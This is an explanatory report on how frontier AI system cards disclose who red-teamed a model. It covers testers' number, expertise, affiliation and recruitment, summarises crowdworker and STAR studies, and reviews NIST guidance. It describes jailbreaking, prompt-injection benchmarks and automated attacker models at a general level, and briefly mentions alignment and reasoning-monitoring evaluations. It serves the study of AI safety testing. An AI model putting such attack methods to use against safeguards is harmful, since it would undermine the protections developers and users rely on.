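# What frontier AI system cards disclose about their red-teamers: numbers, expertise and affiliations

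## What does a system card say about testing, and who does the testing?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it put in place. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both use this name; other developers publish similar documents called "model cards" or "technical reports". These documents matter most for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, because few outsiders can examine them before release. Before a launch, employees, contractors and invited specialists try to make the model misbehave. How much their results prove depends a good deal on who they were, so a card also has to report on the testers.

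Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a short document to accompany a trained model, giving its intended use, its evaluation data and some ethical considerations. According to the essay *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, frontier developers now use its descendants to explain a release to regulators, journalists, researchers and the public. The documents have grown longer accordingly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote in *System Card* that their joint card ran to 120 pages, nearly three times the length of the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

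A system card usually comes out on the day of the model's release and covers tests that the developer ran or arranged beforehand. Anthropic, for example, presents the contents of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 as "pre-deployment evaluations". Developers may revise a card afterwards. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3 and revised it on three later dates that month, correcting some health scores and adding appendices on other products. Not every model gets its own card. GPT-6.1 Terra had only OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), while the next versions, in November, had a new card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). For the safeguards on the smaller GPT-6 Sol, the appendix on that model refers readers to the card for GPT-5.6, from the previous generation.

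The developer writes the card and decides most of what goes into it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper by OpenAI staff, that developers "might choose to disclose" the scope of the testing, the versions tested, and the backgrounds and focus areas of the testers. Developers also publish shorter summaries, such as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra and the model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), and keep other reports internal. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains details that might help an attacker. A developer may therefore have records of its testers even if the card doesn't mention them.

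### Red-teaming and the things that resemble it

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful or unintended behaviour, to find its weaknesses. The term comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a real attacker. *What is Red Teaming?*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, extends it to any structured search for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to the infrastructure around a model. A person who does this work is called a red-teamer or tester. Red-teamers sometimes find problems nobody had thought to look for. Ahmad and colleagues report that those working on GPT-4o, a model that converses in speech, found that it would occasionally answer in an imitation of the user's voice.

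System cards report a great deal of testing that is not red-teaming, or is not done by people. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a program can run it on each new model without a human attacker. ExploitBench, which OpenAI used on Astra, consists of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in a browser; the model must turn each flaw into a working attack. A benchmark can also be built from red-teamers' attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm, holds public contests in which people attack AI models, and it tested Astra on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks selected from its contests of early 2026. These were prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack a model that reads it. OpenAI reports an estimated attack success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts per scenario, against 27.0% for the previous model.

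In automated red-teaming, a second AI model plays the attacker. In Google DeepMind's work on its Gopher model, one of the cases that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a "red-team" model wrote questions likely to draw out harmful answers, the target model answered them, and a scoring model picked out the answers that were harmful. The method produced about 500,000 questions, far more than a team of people could write. Developers measure this kind of effort in computing time. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours. In the same passage, it mentions the advantages that "our red-teamers" had, but doesn't make clear whether these were staff, attacker models or both. Many campaigns combine human and automated methods, with people writing the first few attacks and a model generating many more from them.

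A human baseline is the score that people reach on a test, given for comparison with the model's score. In one exercise, Astra had to shorten the training time of a small language model. OpenAI reports that the best human solution scored 72.38%, on a scale where 100% would mean training took no time. Whoever wrote that solution was not attacking Astra and so should not be counted as one of its red-teamers.

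Red-teaming is hardest to distinguish from what OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls subject-matter expert probing. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of experts devise biological scenarios, work through them with a "helpful-only" model (a version trained to answer any request), and score how much the model would help a novice. OpenAI does not consider this red-teaming, because red-teaming stress-tests particular safeguards and the helpful-only model does not refuse. But the Frontier Model Forum's paper, to which OpenAI contributed a case, counts very similar work by Anthropic with biosecurity experts as red-teaming. The developers have not agreed on a definition, so counts of red-teamers can differ solely because of the definition used.

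### Who the testers are

The most readily available testers are the developer's own employees. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft learned of GPT-4 in October 2022 and brought together more than 20 of its specialists in law, policy, security, engineering and other fields to test it. A later round, on the Bing Chat product that Microsoft was building with the model, involved more than 50. Employees can start early and see material that a company will not show to outsiders for legal or commercial reasons.

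Contractors work for a fee on terms they agree with the developer. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, an outside assessor of an unreleased model is a "Supplier" who performs "Services", and the definition of OpenAI's confidential information includes the supplier's work product. A respected research group may therefore legally be a contractor. Crowdworkers are casual contractors who do small paid tasks through an online platform, and the tasks need not require special training.

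Invited domain experts bring knowledge that the developer lacks. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 and engaged 41 researchers and industry professionals in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. Some invited experts have never attacked an AI system. When Anthropic worked with biosecurity specialists in 2023, it first had to teach them to jailbreak its models, which means wording requests so that a model complies with what it was trained to refuse.

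In bug bounties and public challenges, people choose to enter, and prizes or rankings sort them only afterwards. Gray Swan (2026) says the community around Arena, its contest site, has more than 23,000 red-teamers. That figure comes from a company press release and counts members rather than the people who attacked any given model.

Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test with their own staff and methods. Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges in breaking real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested Astra's knowledge of dangerous biology and how reliably it refuses to share that knowledge. Governments also have evaluators. OpenAI gives the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) two sections of the Astra card, one on the model's alignment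 and one on how well its reasoning can be used to monitor it.

Everyone on this list except the employees is usually called "external", which means only that the developer does not employ them. The term covers both a civil servant and a firm that has sold its services to the same developer for years.

### Four facts about a group of testers

Four facts would let a reader judge what a round of testing is worth.

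1. **Number.** How many people tested the model, and for how long? The answer shows how thorough the search could have been.
2. **Expertise.** What did they know? This determines which harms they could provoke, and which they could recognise on the screen.
3. **Affiliation and independence.** Who employs them, and how much control does the developer have over their pay, access, scope and right to publish? A reader needs this to decide how far to trust a reassuring result.
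4. **Recruitment.** How did the developer find, screen, select and pay them? From this a reader can work out who never had the chance to look.

The number, expertise and affiliations of red-teamers are all harder to summarise than a line in a table would suggest. For example, the Frontier Model Forum reports that 41 people tested GPT-4, but not how many hours they worked. For Anthropic's biosecurity work, it reports more than 150 hours of testing, but not how many people took part. Neither figure can be inferred from the other, as 41 people might each have spent an afternoon or a month. Counting organisations is even less precise, because a firm may assign two people or twenty.

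Expertise probably matters more as models improve. Anyone can recognise a slur, but it takes a virologist to tell a workable laboratory protocol from one that only looks plausible. Ahmad and colleagues expect the knowledge that testers need to keep rising. They also take a broad view of expertise, listing profession, education, gender, age, location and languages spoken among the things that may vary in a well-chosen group. The Frontier Model Forum's paper acknowledges that the results of manual probing also vary with the tester's creativity.

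This report treats affiliation and independence together because an assessor's employer is only partial evidence of independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors regardless of their results, though some decline. It also has them sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. Gray Swan distinguishes between its private evaluations for AI laboratories and its public ones, which it funds itself and over which it keeps full editorial control. The same firm can therefore be more independent on one job than on another, and readers couldn't tell which kind of job it was from a card that gave only the firm's name.

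OpenAI chose its GPT-4 experts for prior research or experience in the risk areas it had already chosen. This is sensible, but it tends to select people who share the developer's idea of where the danger lies. Testers may also have their own reasons to take part. Ahmad and colleagues worry about "picking early winners", because red-teamers often have research or business interests and early access to a model gives them a head start on their rivals.

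A system card can cite external testing while disclosing little about the testers. In the opening summary of the Astra card, OpenAI states that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessors, citing offline tests and a "program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation". The summary does not give the number of external testers, their expertise, whether they were paid or whether OpenAI already knew them. The phrase "external experts" would be no more informative. The body of the card includes more detail. OpenAI engaged four "private red-teaming organizations" through longstanding relationships, and they combined human skill with automated methods. The card does not name these organizations or give the number of people involved.

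The same card says that OpenAI surveyed 14 "external experts" when it set provisional thresholds for several biology tests. In that role they advised on the thresholds, though a hasty reader could easily mistake them for red-teamers.

### Why one card may cover several campaigns

A campaign is one bounded round of red-teaming, with its own testers, target and period. Ahmad and colleagues define a campaign by its scope, which may be a particular model, system or issue, and treat choosing the testers as the first step in planning one. A single release commonly needs several campaigns, most obviously because different dangers call for different people. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, it gave more weight to misleading images and biased portrayals of people. A large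 general-purpose model raises most of these concerns at once, and nobody is an expert in all of them.

The system being tested also changes during testing. Microsoft's first group tested GPT-4 without any of Microsoft's own safeguards and was free to look for anything that could go wrong. Its second, larger group worked in weekly sprints on a nearly finished product with the safeguards in place. The first group's findings are weak evidence of how well those safeguards worked, because the safeguards did not exist yet. One organisation can also get different versions of a model for the same launch. SecureBio used a helpful-only version of Astra to measure what the model could do and safeguarded versions to measure what it would refuse.

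The Astra card therefore covers several exercises. SecureBio worked on biology, Irregular on cyberattacks and Gray Swan on prompt injection, while the four unnamed organisations looked for jailbreaks. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, examined alignment. OpenAI's own security experts supervised Astra as it attacked a browser and an operating system, and were told not to give it any ideas. It would be a mistake to combine these groups into a single number of testers for the model, because a virologist at SecureBio doesn't make the search for browser exploits more thorough. The four facts apply to each campaign separately, and a developer may disclose most of them for one campaign and hardly any for another.

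## Does it matter who the testers were?

The number, expertise, affiliation and recruitment of a model's testers are worth disclosing only if different testers would have reported different things. Nobody doubts that they would in virology, but for most other red-teaming the evidence is mixed. Red-teaming involves both attacking the model and judging whether its answers are harmful. The same person often does both, but their background could matter a great deal for one job and very little for the other.

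### A crowd of 324

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), an early study from Anthropic, gives an unusually full account of its testers. It describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, and 17 through Upwork, a site for freelancers. In short written conversations, the workers tried to make an AI assistant say harmful things on topics they chose, and they rated each attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers assigned workers at random to twelve models, and the workers did not know which one was answering. The models were of four types, each in three sizes. One type had no particular safety measure, and the other three each had a different one.

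About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks, or some 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Only 115 of the 324 workers filled in a demographic survey. Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had a college degree, about twice the national share, and none gave an age under 25. The researchers collected the data anonymously and could not match survey answers to attacks, so there is no way to tell from the survey whether age, education or anything else made a difference.

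Ganguli and colleagues estimated how good each worker was at drawing out harmful answers, and found that some were particularly effective and others were not. Their main results hardly changed when they controlled for the most prolific workers and for the unusually good and bad ones. This is the best evidence in the study that the makeup of the group matters little, but the main results were comparisons between models, such as the finding that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger. Random assignment gave every model a similar mixture of strong and weak attackers, so differences between attackers should have had little effect on these comparisons. When a developer compares a new model with its predecessor and a different group tested each one, differences between the groups could affect the result.

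The crowd did less well at finding every kind of attack. The models had learned partly from Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. They think more domain experts might have tried such attacks, but add that they could simply have mentioned code in the instructions. Anthropic's own staff, who probably knew things the crowd did not, tested informally and found a class of successful attacks that did not appear in the crowd's data.

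The way testers were paid may also have affected the results. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so those who worked quickly earned more per hour than those who took more care. Some produced many near-identical attempts, which the researchers attribute to this incentive. The same people might have worked differently for an hourly wage.

Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that their workers could do the second job, rating the attacks. Some workers had asked the model about weapons or drugs, and they may not have known enough about weapons or chemistry to judge how dangerous its answers were. Even on ordinary topics people disagreed. Three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, and the agreement between them and the original attackers was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the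 researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A success rate from this kind of testing therefore depends partly on who did the rating.

### The effective number of testers

A simple formula corrects a headcount for uneven work. Write *p*₁ for the first tester's share of all the attacks, *p*₂ for the second tester's share, and so on up to the last tester, *n*. The effective number of testers is then:

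*N* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

If everyone does the same amount of work, the formula gives the ordinary headcount. For ten testers who each do a tenth of the work, it gives 1 / (10 × 0.1²) = 10. If one of the ten does nearly all the work, the result is close to 1. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market.

For the Anthropic crowd, suppose the 50 busiest workers shared 80% of the attacks equally and the other 274 shared the remaining 20% equally. Each of the 50 made 1.6% of the attacks, so their squared shares add up to 50 × 0.016² = 0.0128. Each of the 274 made about 0.073%, and their squared shares add up to about 0.00015. The effective number is 1 / 0.01295, or about 77. Recruiting another 274 occasional workers to share the same 20% would raise it by less than one.

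The effective number is at most 77 given these totals, because any unevenness within either group lowers it. If ten of the busy 50 had done half of that group's attacks, the effective number would be about 50. A document that reported "324 testers" for such a campaign would be accurate, but a reader who assumed that all 324 searched equally hard would overestimate the effective number by a factor of four or more.

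The formula measures only how evenly people shared the work, not what they knew or how they differed. Seventy-seven people from one profession may well search less widely than twenty from different professions. An occasional tester can also find the most important failure, but the formula gives almost no weight to someone who made only 28 attempts.

### Attackers and judges

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and Google, came closer to an experiment on the testers themselves. In January 2024, 225 people spent 1,614 hours attacking a proprietary language model and produced 8,360 dialogues, an average of about 37 dialogues and seven hours per person. Annotators, many of whom were also red-teamers, spent a further 1,622 hours judging the results. All participants lived in the United States, and the researchers paid them by time so that nobody had a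 reason to rush.

Part of the study concerned hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes about groups defined by race, gender or both. The researchers used "demographic matching", which means giving tasks about a group to its members. They assigned half of the attacks on each group to members and half to outsiders. Members normally did the judging, but the researchers also collected judgements from outsiders so that they could examine the effect of group membership on both attacking and judging.

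| What the researchers measured | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges who found that the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Judges who found that the model broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Judges who found a violation, both rules together | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attackers who made the model break the rule they were given | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
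| Attackers who made the model break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if membership had no real effect. (For both rules together, the running text of the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30%, which appears to be a mistake, since its own tables have 38% or 39%.)

Group membership affected judges' ratings, at least for hate speech. Members and outsiders also seem to have noticed different things: members objected more often to indirect allusions and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often faulted the model for letting a user's offensive remark pass. When two judges' ratings were far apart, a third judge read their reasons and added a rating, so that a minority view was not simply lost in an average.

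Success rates did not differ significantly between attackers who belonged to the targeted group and those who did not. Weidinger and colleagues had thought that people might attack their own group more realistically because they know the tropes, but the success rates do not support this. The gap of six percentage points in the last row could be chance or a modest real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The success rates also do not show whether the two groups of attackers found the same failures.

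The researchers also had medical professionals judge medical topics and fact-checkers judge public-interest topics, reasonably assuming that experts judge more reliably in their own field. They did not compare these experts with lay judges, so STAR provides evidence about the effect of group membership but not of professional training. It does suggest that reports should describe the people who judge the outputs as fully as the people who attack the model. Weidinger and colleagues note that very few red-teaming reports document their annotators' demographics.

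### What the testers had been told to look for

One argument against giving much weight to who the testers were is that their instructions also shape what they test. Each assignment in STAR named the rule to break and, where relevant, the group to target. Weidinger and colleagues compared the STAR dialogues with those from Anthropic's crowdworkers and from a public contest at DEF CON, a security conference, in August 2023, sorting them by subject into twenty clusters. The STAR dialogues were mostly about gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine, as the assignments required. Anthropic's crowdworkers focused on malicious acts, crime and sexually explicit stories, and the DEF CON contestants on passwords, personal data and questions about how the model was trained.

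The three exercises differed in their instructions, models and dates as well as their testers, so the DEF CON result may not be due to people at a hacking conference looking for the things hackers care about. The researchers acknowledge that they compared existing datasets and did not vary one factor at a time. The comparison does show how much all three groups missed. Of 3,165 real conversations that ordinary users had flagged because the model behaved badly, 426 fell into a cluster about software and image analysis, compared with 12 of the 11,626 red-team dialogues. Access explains some of this gap, since the STAR participants could not upload files to the model, and choosing different testers would not have changed that.

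Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of instructions directly in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. Feffer had led an earlier review that criticised red-teaming for its lack of structure. For the new paper, the team first reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 with human testers and 190 with automated ones, and found that instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. For example, organisers differed in whether they named a single risk or asked for anything harmful, and in how fully they defined harm, if at all.

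They then ran a simulation using five real sets of instructions written for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and UK AISI. An AI model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to a person's autonomy, body or mind) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model then followed each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five target models, or 22,500 in all. The researchers discarded failed responses, which left 20,812 attacks, and another AI model judged whether each one had succeeded.

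The success rate was 18.3% when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they gave a specific case. It was lower with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). It was higher when the instructions included examples (21.7% against 14.4%) and lower when they defined the harm (15.1% against 18.7%). In the paper's statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm named multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31, which suggests that an organiser's choice of subject matters nearly as much as the choice of model to attack.

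The findings on examples and definitions are less certain than the rest. Whether a version contained them depended on which of the five originals it came from, so other differences between the originals could have produced the effect. The statistical model explains only about a tenth of the variation in outcomes. Still, a low success rate may mean that the model is safe or that the instructions were poor, and a reader who has not seen the instructions can't tell which. Feffer and colleagues conclude that developers should disclose their instructions, or at least describe them.

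The main experiment cannot show that instructions matter more than testers, because the attacker was always the same AI model and its expertise never varied. The paper also acknowledges that a simulation is no substitute for research with people. One of its checks suggests that the attacker's ability does matter. When a more capable model was the attacker, the success rates against the same targets all rose, while the pattern among the instructions stayed the same. The stronger model had also rewritten the instructions, so better attacking may not explain the whole increase. But if an artificial attacker's ability makes a difference, a human attacker's probably does too.

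Automated attackers have no profession or employer, but Feffer and colleagues think that using them shifts the question of who the testers were to other people. People still have to write the instructions and check the outputs, and a reader would want to know who they were and which model did the attacking.

### Experts, novices and volunteers

The cleanest test of expertise would give specialists and novices the same model, instructions and number of hours, and have one panel judge both sets of results. Neither the Anthropic crowd study nor STAR did this. Such a comparison would also be hard to reconstruct from past exercises. In an appendix to the framing paper, Feffer and colleagues sort the 38 exercises with human testers by who took part, but they assign a level of expertise to only 15. Nine of the 15 used domain experts, four used experienced red-teamers (one exercise used both), two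 used crowdworkers and one used the general public. The appendix gives a size for 19 exercises, of which 15 had fewer than 100 testers, and a duration for nine. The missing details may have been reported somewhere, but the appendix doesn't contain enough information to work out whether the experts found more.

Another difficulty is that organisers write instructions for the testers they have, as the five sets in the simulation show. Gray Swan's went to cybersecurity professionals, who received $2,000 for ten hours' work, and told them to proceed "as you normally would". That instruction works for people who break into computer systems for a living but is useless to anyone else. KAIST paid $38 to people who had experienced a particular Korean stereotype, and gave them cards with suggestions in case they got stuck. Had the two groups swapped instructions, both would probably have done worse.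 Research on framing outside AI, which Feffer and colleagues cite, also suggests that experts interpret and question the wording of a task differently from other people. The effect of instructions may therefore depend on who reads them, in which case there is no single answer to whether testers or instructions matter more.

Good support can make up for some missing expertise. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites work by Dominique and others in which prompt templates helped non-expert red-teamers perform better. This supports the view that testers' expertise matters less, but probably only to a limited extent, because a novice can't use a template to judge whether the model's answer would work in a laboratory.

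Organisers can also select testers by results instead of credentials. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public exercise in autumn 2024, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and open to any adult US resident. The 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers of a second exercise, held at a security conference that October, chose their team from the 30 highest scorers. Selecting by score is sensible, given the finding that some crowdworkers are much better than others, but it favours people who are good at contests. The scores also came from tasks such as eliciting film spoilers, whereas the second exercise was about office software. Kennedy and colleagues argue that a varied public team brings knowledge of norms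 and contexts that a developer's own staff lack. The argument is plausible but untested, because they do not compare their volunteers with staff, specialists or paid crowdworkers.

Testers' backgrounds may also affect how they approach the work before testing begins. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design or evaluate collections of red-team prompts. It reports that practitioners' disciplines shaped whether they treated red-teaming as open exploration or as classifying outputs. Someone who sees the job as classification will presumably spend more time on known categories of harm and less on looking for new ones. Interviews can't show how many failures people find, so this is a reason to expect a team's composition to affect its results, but it doesn't tell us how large the effect is.

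### What the organisation allows

Even well-chosen testers can achieve little if their employer ignores or obstructs them. Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, outsourced workers, product managers and university researchers. They found that organisational resistance and inertia made the work less effective. Companies marginalised vulnerable red-teamers, and subtle risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after the product was in use.

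This is the strongest reason to doubt that even a detailed list of testers would show how good the testing was. But the interviews do not separate the effects of the organisation from those of the people in it. The interviewees were 26 years old on average, only two were women, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. Some of the failures that Ren and colleagues attribute to organisations may have come from giving the job to young and inexperienced people.

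## What does guidance ask developers to state about testers?

Most guidance on red-teaming treats the choice of testers as important, but very little of it calls for developers to tell the public whom they chose. This gap is easy to miss because a guideline can call for a developer to assemble a suitable team, to record who was on it, or to publish that record.

A developer might recruit six virologists, keep their names and qualifications on file, and credit only "external experts" in its system card. A regulator who saw the file could judge whether six virologists were enough, but a reader of the card would not even know that the testers were virologists. The word "document" obscures this difference between recording and publishing, since a company can document its testing thoroughly in files it never publishes.

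Nearly all the guidance is voluntary. Governments, researchers and developers have each written some of it. OpenAI's white paper on external red-teaming, for example, leaves developers to decide whether to disclose testers' backgrounds.

### The US government's draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) separates the three requests more clearly than most guidance does. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and the document is also numbered NIST AI 800-1. Its voluntary guidelines cover the deliberate misuse of a powerful model to harm public safety or national security, for instance by developing a biological weapon or attacking computer systems. For each practice, the institute recommends how to carry it out and then lists, under the heading "documentation",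 information that could show whether and how a developer did so.

In Practice 4.2, on red-teaming a model's safeguards, the institute recommends choosing a red team for its ability to succeed at the task, taking into account its "relevant domain expertise", its "independence from the model developer", its "diversity of perspectives" and whether its members have incentives that conflict with the goal. It also advises developers to compare the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a real attacker. If the team falls short, developers can compensate by giving it more access to the model or by splitting a hard task into easier parts.

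All of that concerns assembling the team. For the same practice, the institute also asks developers to document each exercise, including "the composition and expertise of the red team" and the resources, access and time it had. "Composition" might cover the number of testers, their employers and how the developer found them, but the institute does not define the word. The list does not explicitly include independence, although it is one of the grounds for choosing the team. A developer could therefore write "twelve security engineers, two weeks" without saying that all twelve were its own staff.

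The list also includes the red team's own feedback on how to interpret the outcome. This feedback would help people outside the company check the developer's account if they could see it.

Objective 7 covers publication and barely mentions testers. Practice 7.1 asks developers to publish regular transparency reports giving the methods and results of their evaluations, in as much detail as public safety allows. The recommendations also cover safeguards, the data used to build the model, and the internal processes behind risk assessments and deployment decisions, but not the makeup of the red team. A method arguably includes the people who carry it out, but a developer could read the recommendation more narrowly and leave them out without obviously breaking it.

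Under Practice 7.2, developers should share more detailed information about their risk management, as appropriate, with a different audience: other developers, companies that deploy the model and "other entities across the AI supply chain". The information should be at least as detailed as the lists of what to document, so it would include the red team's composition and expertise. It is unclear whether the public should get it. An earlier chapter includes users and the public among the actors in the supply chain, but another recommendation under Practice 7.2 mentions the supply chain "and the public" as though they were separate. The institute also accepts that a developer may have to restrict sensitive details, in some cases to national security authorities alone.

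Whether a developer is asked to describe its testers also depends on what it calls red-teaming. Practice 4.1 covers tests of what a model can do. The institute advises developers to consult experts when they create these tests, but its documentation list covers tasks, results, prompts and settings, not the people involved. OpenAI's panels of biology experts, whom it does not regard as red-teamers, would probably fall under this practice. A developer could therefore avoid the request to describe its testers by classifying an exercise as a capability test. For bug bounties, the institute similarly asks for the terms and the procedure for submitting flaws, but not for who took part.

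AI 800-1 has never had much force and may never gain more. The first draft appeared in July 2024 and the second in January 2025, after more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society sent in comments, according to NIST. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page listing the institute's work, invited further comments until March 15, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in an online tracker of technology policy, records the end of that consultation but no final version.

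NIST is also working on other kinds of evaluation. Its draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, and it expects to produce voluntary guidelines for further types of evaluation later. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft method for organisations designing their own evaluations. Comments are open until October 6, 2026.

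Two other government texts cover who should be on the team. NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1, published in July 2024), which is also voluntary, links the quality of red-teaming to the team's background and expertise, and favours teams that are varied in demographics and discipline. It advises developers to check that the people running such exercises did not work directly on building the same model. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, lists "expert capability assessment" as a type of evaluation and notes that judging whether a system can do specialised work at a professional level takes expertise in the field.

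### What six exercises disclosed

An earlier review by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), criticised red-teaming for its lack of structure and examined what organisers had disclosed. They searched for reports and news stories about recent exercises and found six: Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's crowdworker study, Anthropic's work on national security risks, and the public contest at DEF CON. They asked the same questions about each, including who the evaluators were and what time, computing power, expertise and access they had. They also surveyed 104 research papers and analysed public comments to NIST.

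Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that their six cases, which had attracted publicity, are not a representative sample. They could also study only what the organisers had disclosed, so any variation they found in the teams partly reflects differences in reporting.

Even so, the teams had little in common. Three exercises used hand-picked specialists in fields such as national security, healthcare and law, from inside or outside the company. Two used crowds, and the Gopher exercise used a language model as the attacker.

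The teams' resources differed just as much. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and used the model only through an API, which let them send it requests but not see its inner workings. The specialists had fewer limits on their time, and some used versions of the model without safety guardrails. In two of the six cases, red-teaming lasted six or seven months before release.

Feffer and colleagues observed that crowds tended to stick to risks that were quick to provoke, while specialists chose different risks and explored them in more detail. They attribute this to both the choice of people and the resources available. The effects of the two can't be separated in the six cases, because the specialists also had more time. A system card's description of its testers' expertise is therefore of limited use to readers unless they also know how long the testers worked.

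In three of the six cases, the organisers published examples of the harmful outputs that testers had found. Organisers usually disclosed costs for crowdworkers, such as the hourly rate, but not for specialists, and none published the full cost of the exercise. Feffer and colleagues consider costs fairly safe to publish, at least compared with examples of harmful output, and suggest that cost figures would help outside groups plan their own tests.

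The research literature offered developers few better examples. In 20 of the 104 papers, people carried out the attacks and checked the results by hand. These teams usually consisted of the researchers themselves, a company's internal auditors or outside contractors. Feffer and colleagues sorted the papers by type of risk and method of attack rather than by team, because the papers focused more on threats and methods than on who was on the teams or what resources they had.

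The review does give a reason to want to know testers' affiliations. An internal team has a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release. An external team may be more willing to recommend it but often has no power to enforce it. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a mixed team could help if someone is accountable for disclosing its recommendations. Readers would then need to know which testers were employees.

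#### Questions for planners

At the end of the review is a bank of questions for organisers to consider before, during and after an exercise. Six of them concern the makeup of the team:

- What were the criteria for including or excluding members, and why?
- How diverse is the team across the relevant demographic characteristics?
- How many members are internal and how many external?
- How is subject-matter expertise distributed among them?
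- What biases or blind spots might this team have?
- What incentives or disincentives do members have to contribute?

Together, these questions touch on all four facts about a group of testers, though they cover some thinly. A count of internal and external members gives their number but not their employers, and an organiser could answer the question about incentives without mentioning pay. The question about blind spots is more searching than anything in AI 800-1 because it asks the organiser what the chosen people are likely to miss.

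However, Feffer and colleagues wrote the questions to guide the planning of an exercise, and did not propose that every report answer them. Their minimum list for a report has four other items: the resources the exercise consumed, whether it succeeded by measures set in advance, what the organisers did about the findings, and what other evaluations the model underwent. The list does not mention the composition of the team. The question bank does count "access to subject-matter expertise" as a resource, so a generous reading of the minimum might include some account of expertise, but not the number of testers, their employers or how the organiser found them.

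This omission is surprising because Feffer and colleagues argue that a team's composition shapes what it finds. It means that a developer could follow their entire minimum list without describing any testers. The omission may simply reflect how early the work was. They present the question bank as the start of a discussion, not as finished guidelines, and one of their main complaints was that no reporting standard existed.

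#### What companies and campaigners asked NIST for

Before writing its guidance, NIST asked in December 2023 for advice on red-teaming and other subjects. Both companies and civil society groups complained that the term "red-teaming" was vague and wanted a clear definition. Many commenters also wanted a range of viewpoints in testing.

They disagreed about the role of outsiders. Google wanted guidelines to require or recommend external red-teaming only "where necessary and technologically feasible", but did not explain how to assess feasibility. Intel preferred to begin with technical AI experts and professional red-teamers and bring in domain experts as needed. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted people with jailbreaking experience to work with domain experts, and wanted red-teamers to be representative of the system's expected users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stressed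 independent auditing and red-teaming.

External testing had more support in principle than the companies' comments suggest. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey by Schuett and others in which 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that labs trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models. But the survey question, like the dispute over outsiders, is about who should do the testing. A developer could commission an external red team and still publish nothing about its members.

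### Detailed rules for graders, none for red-teamers

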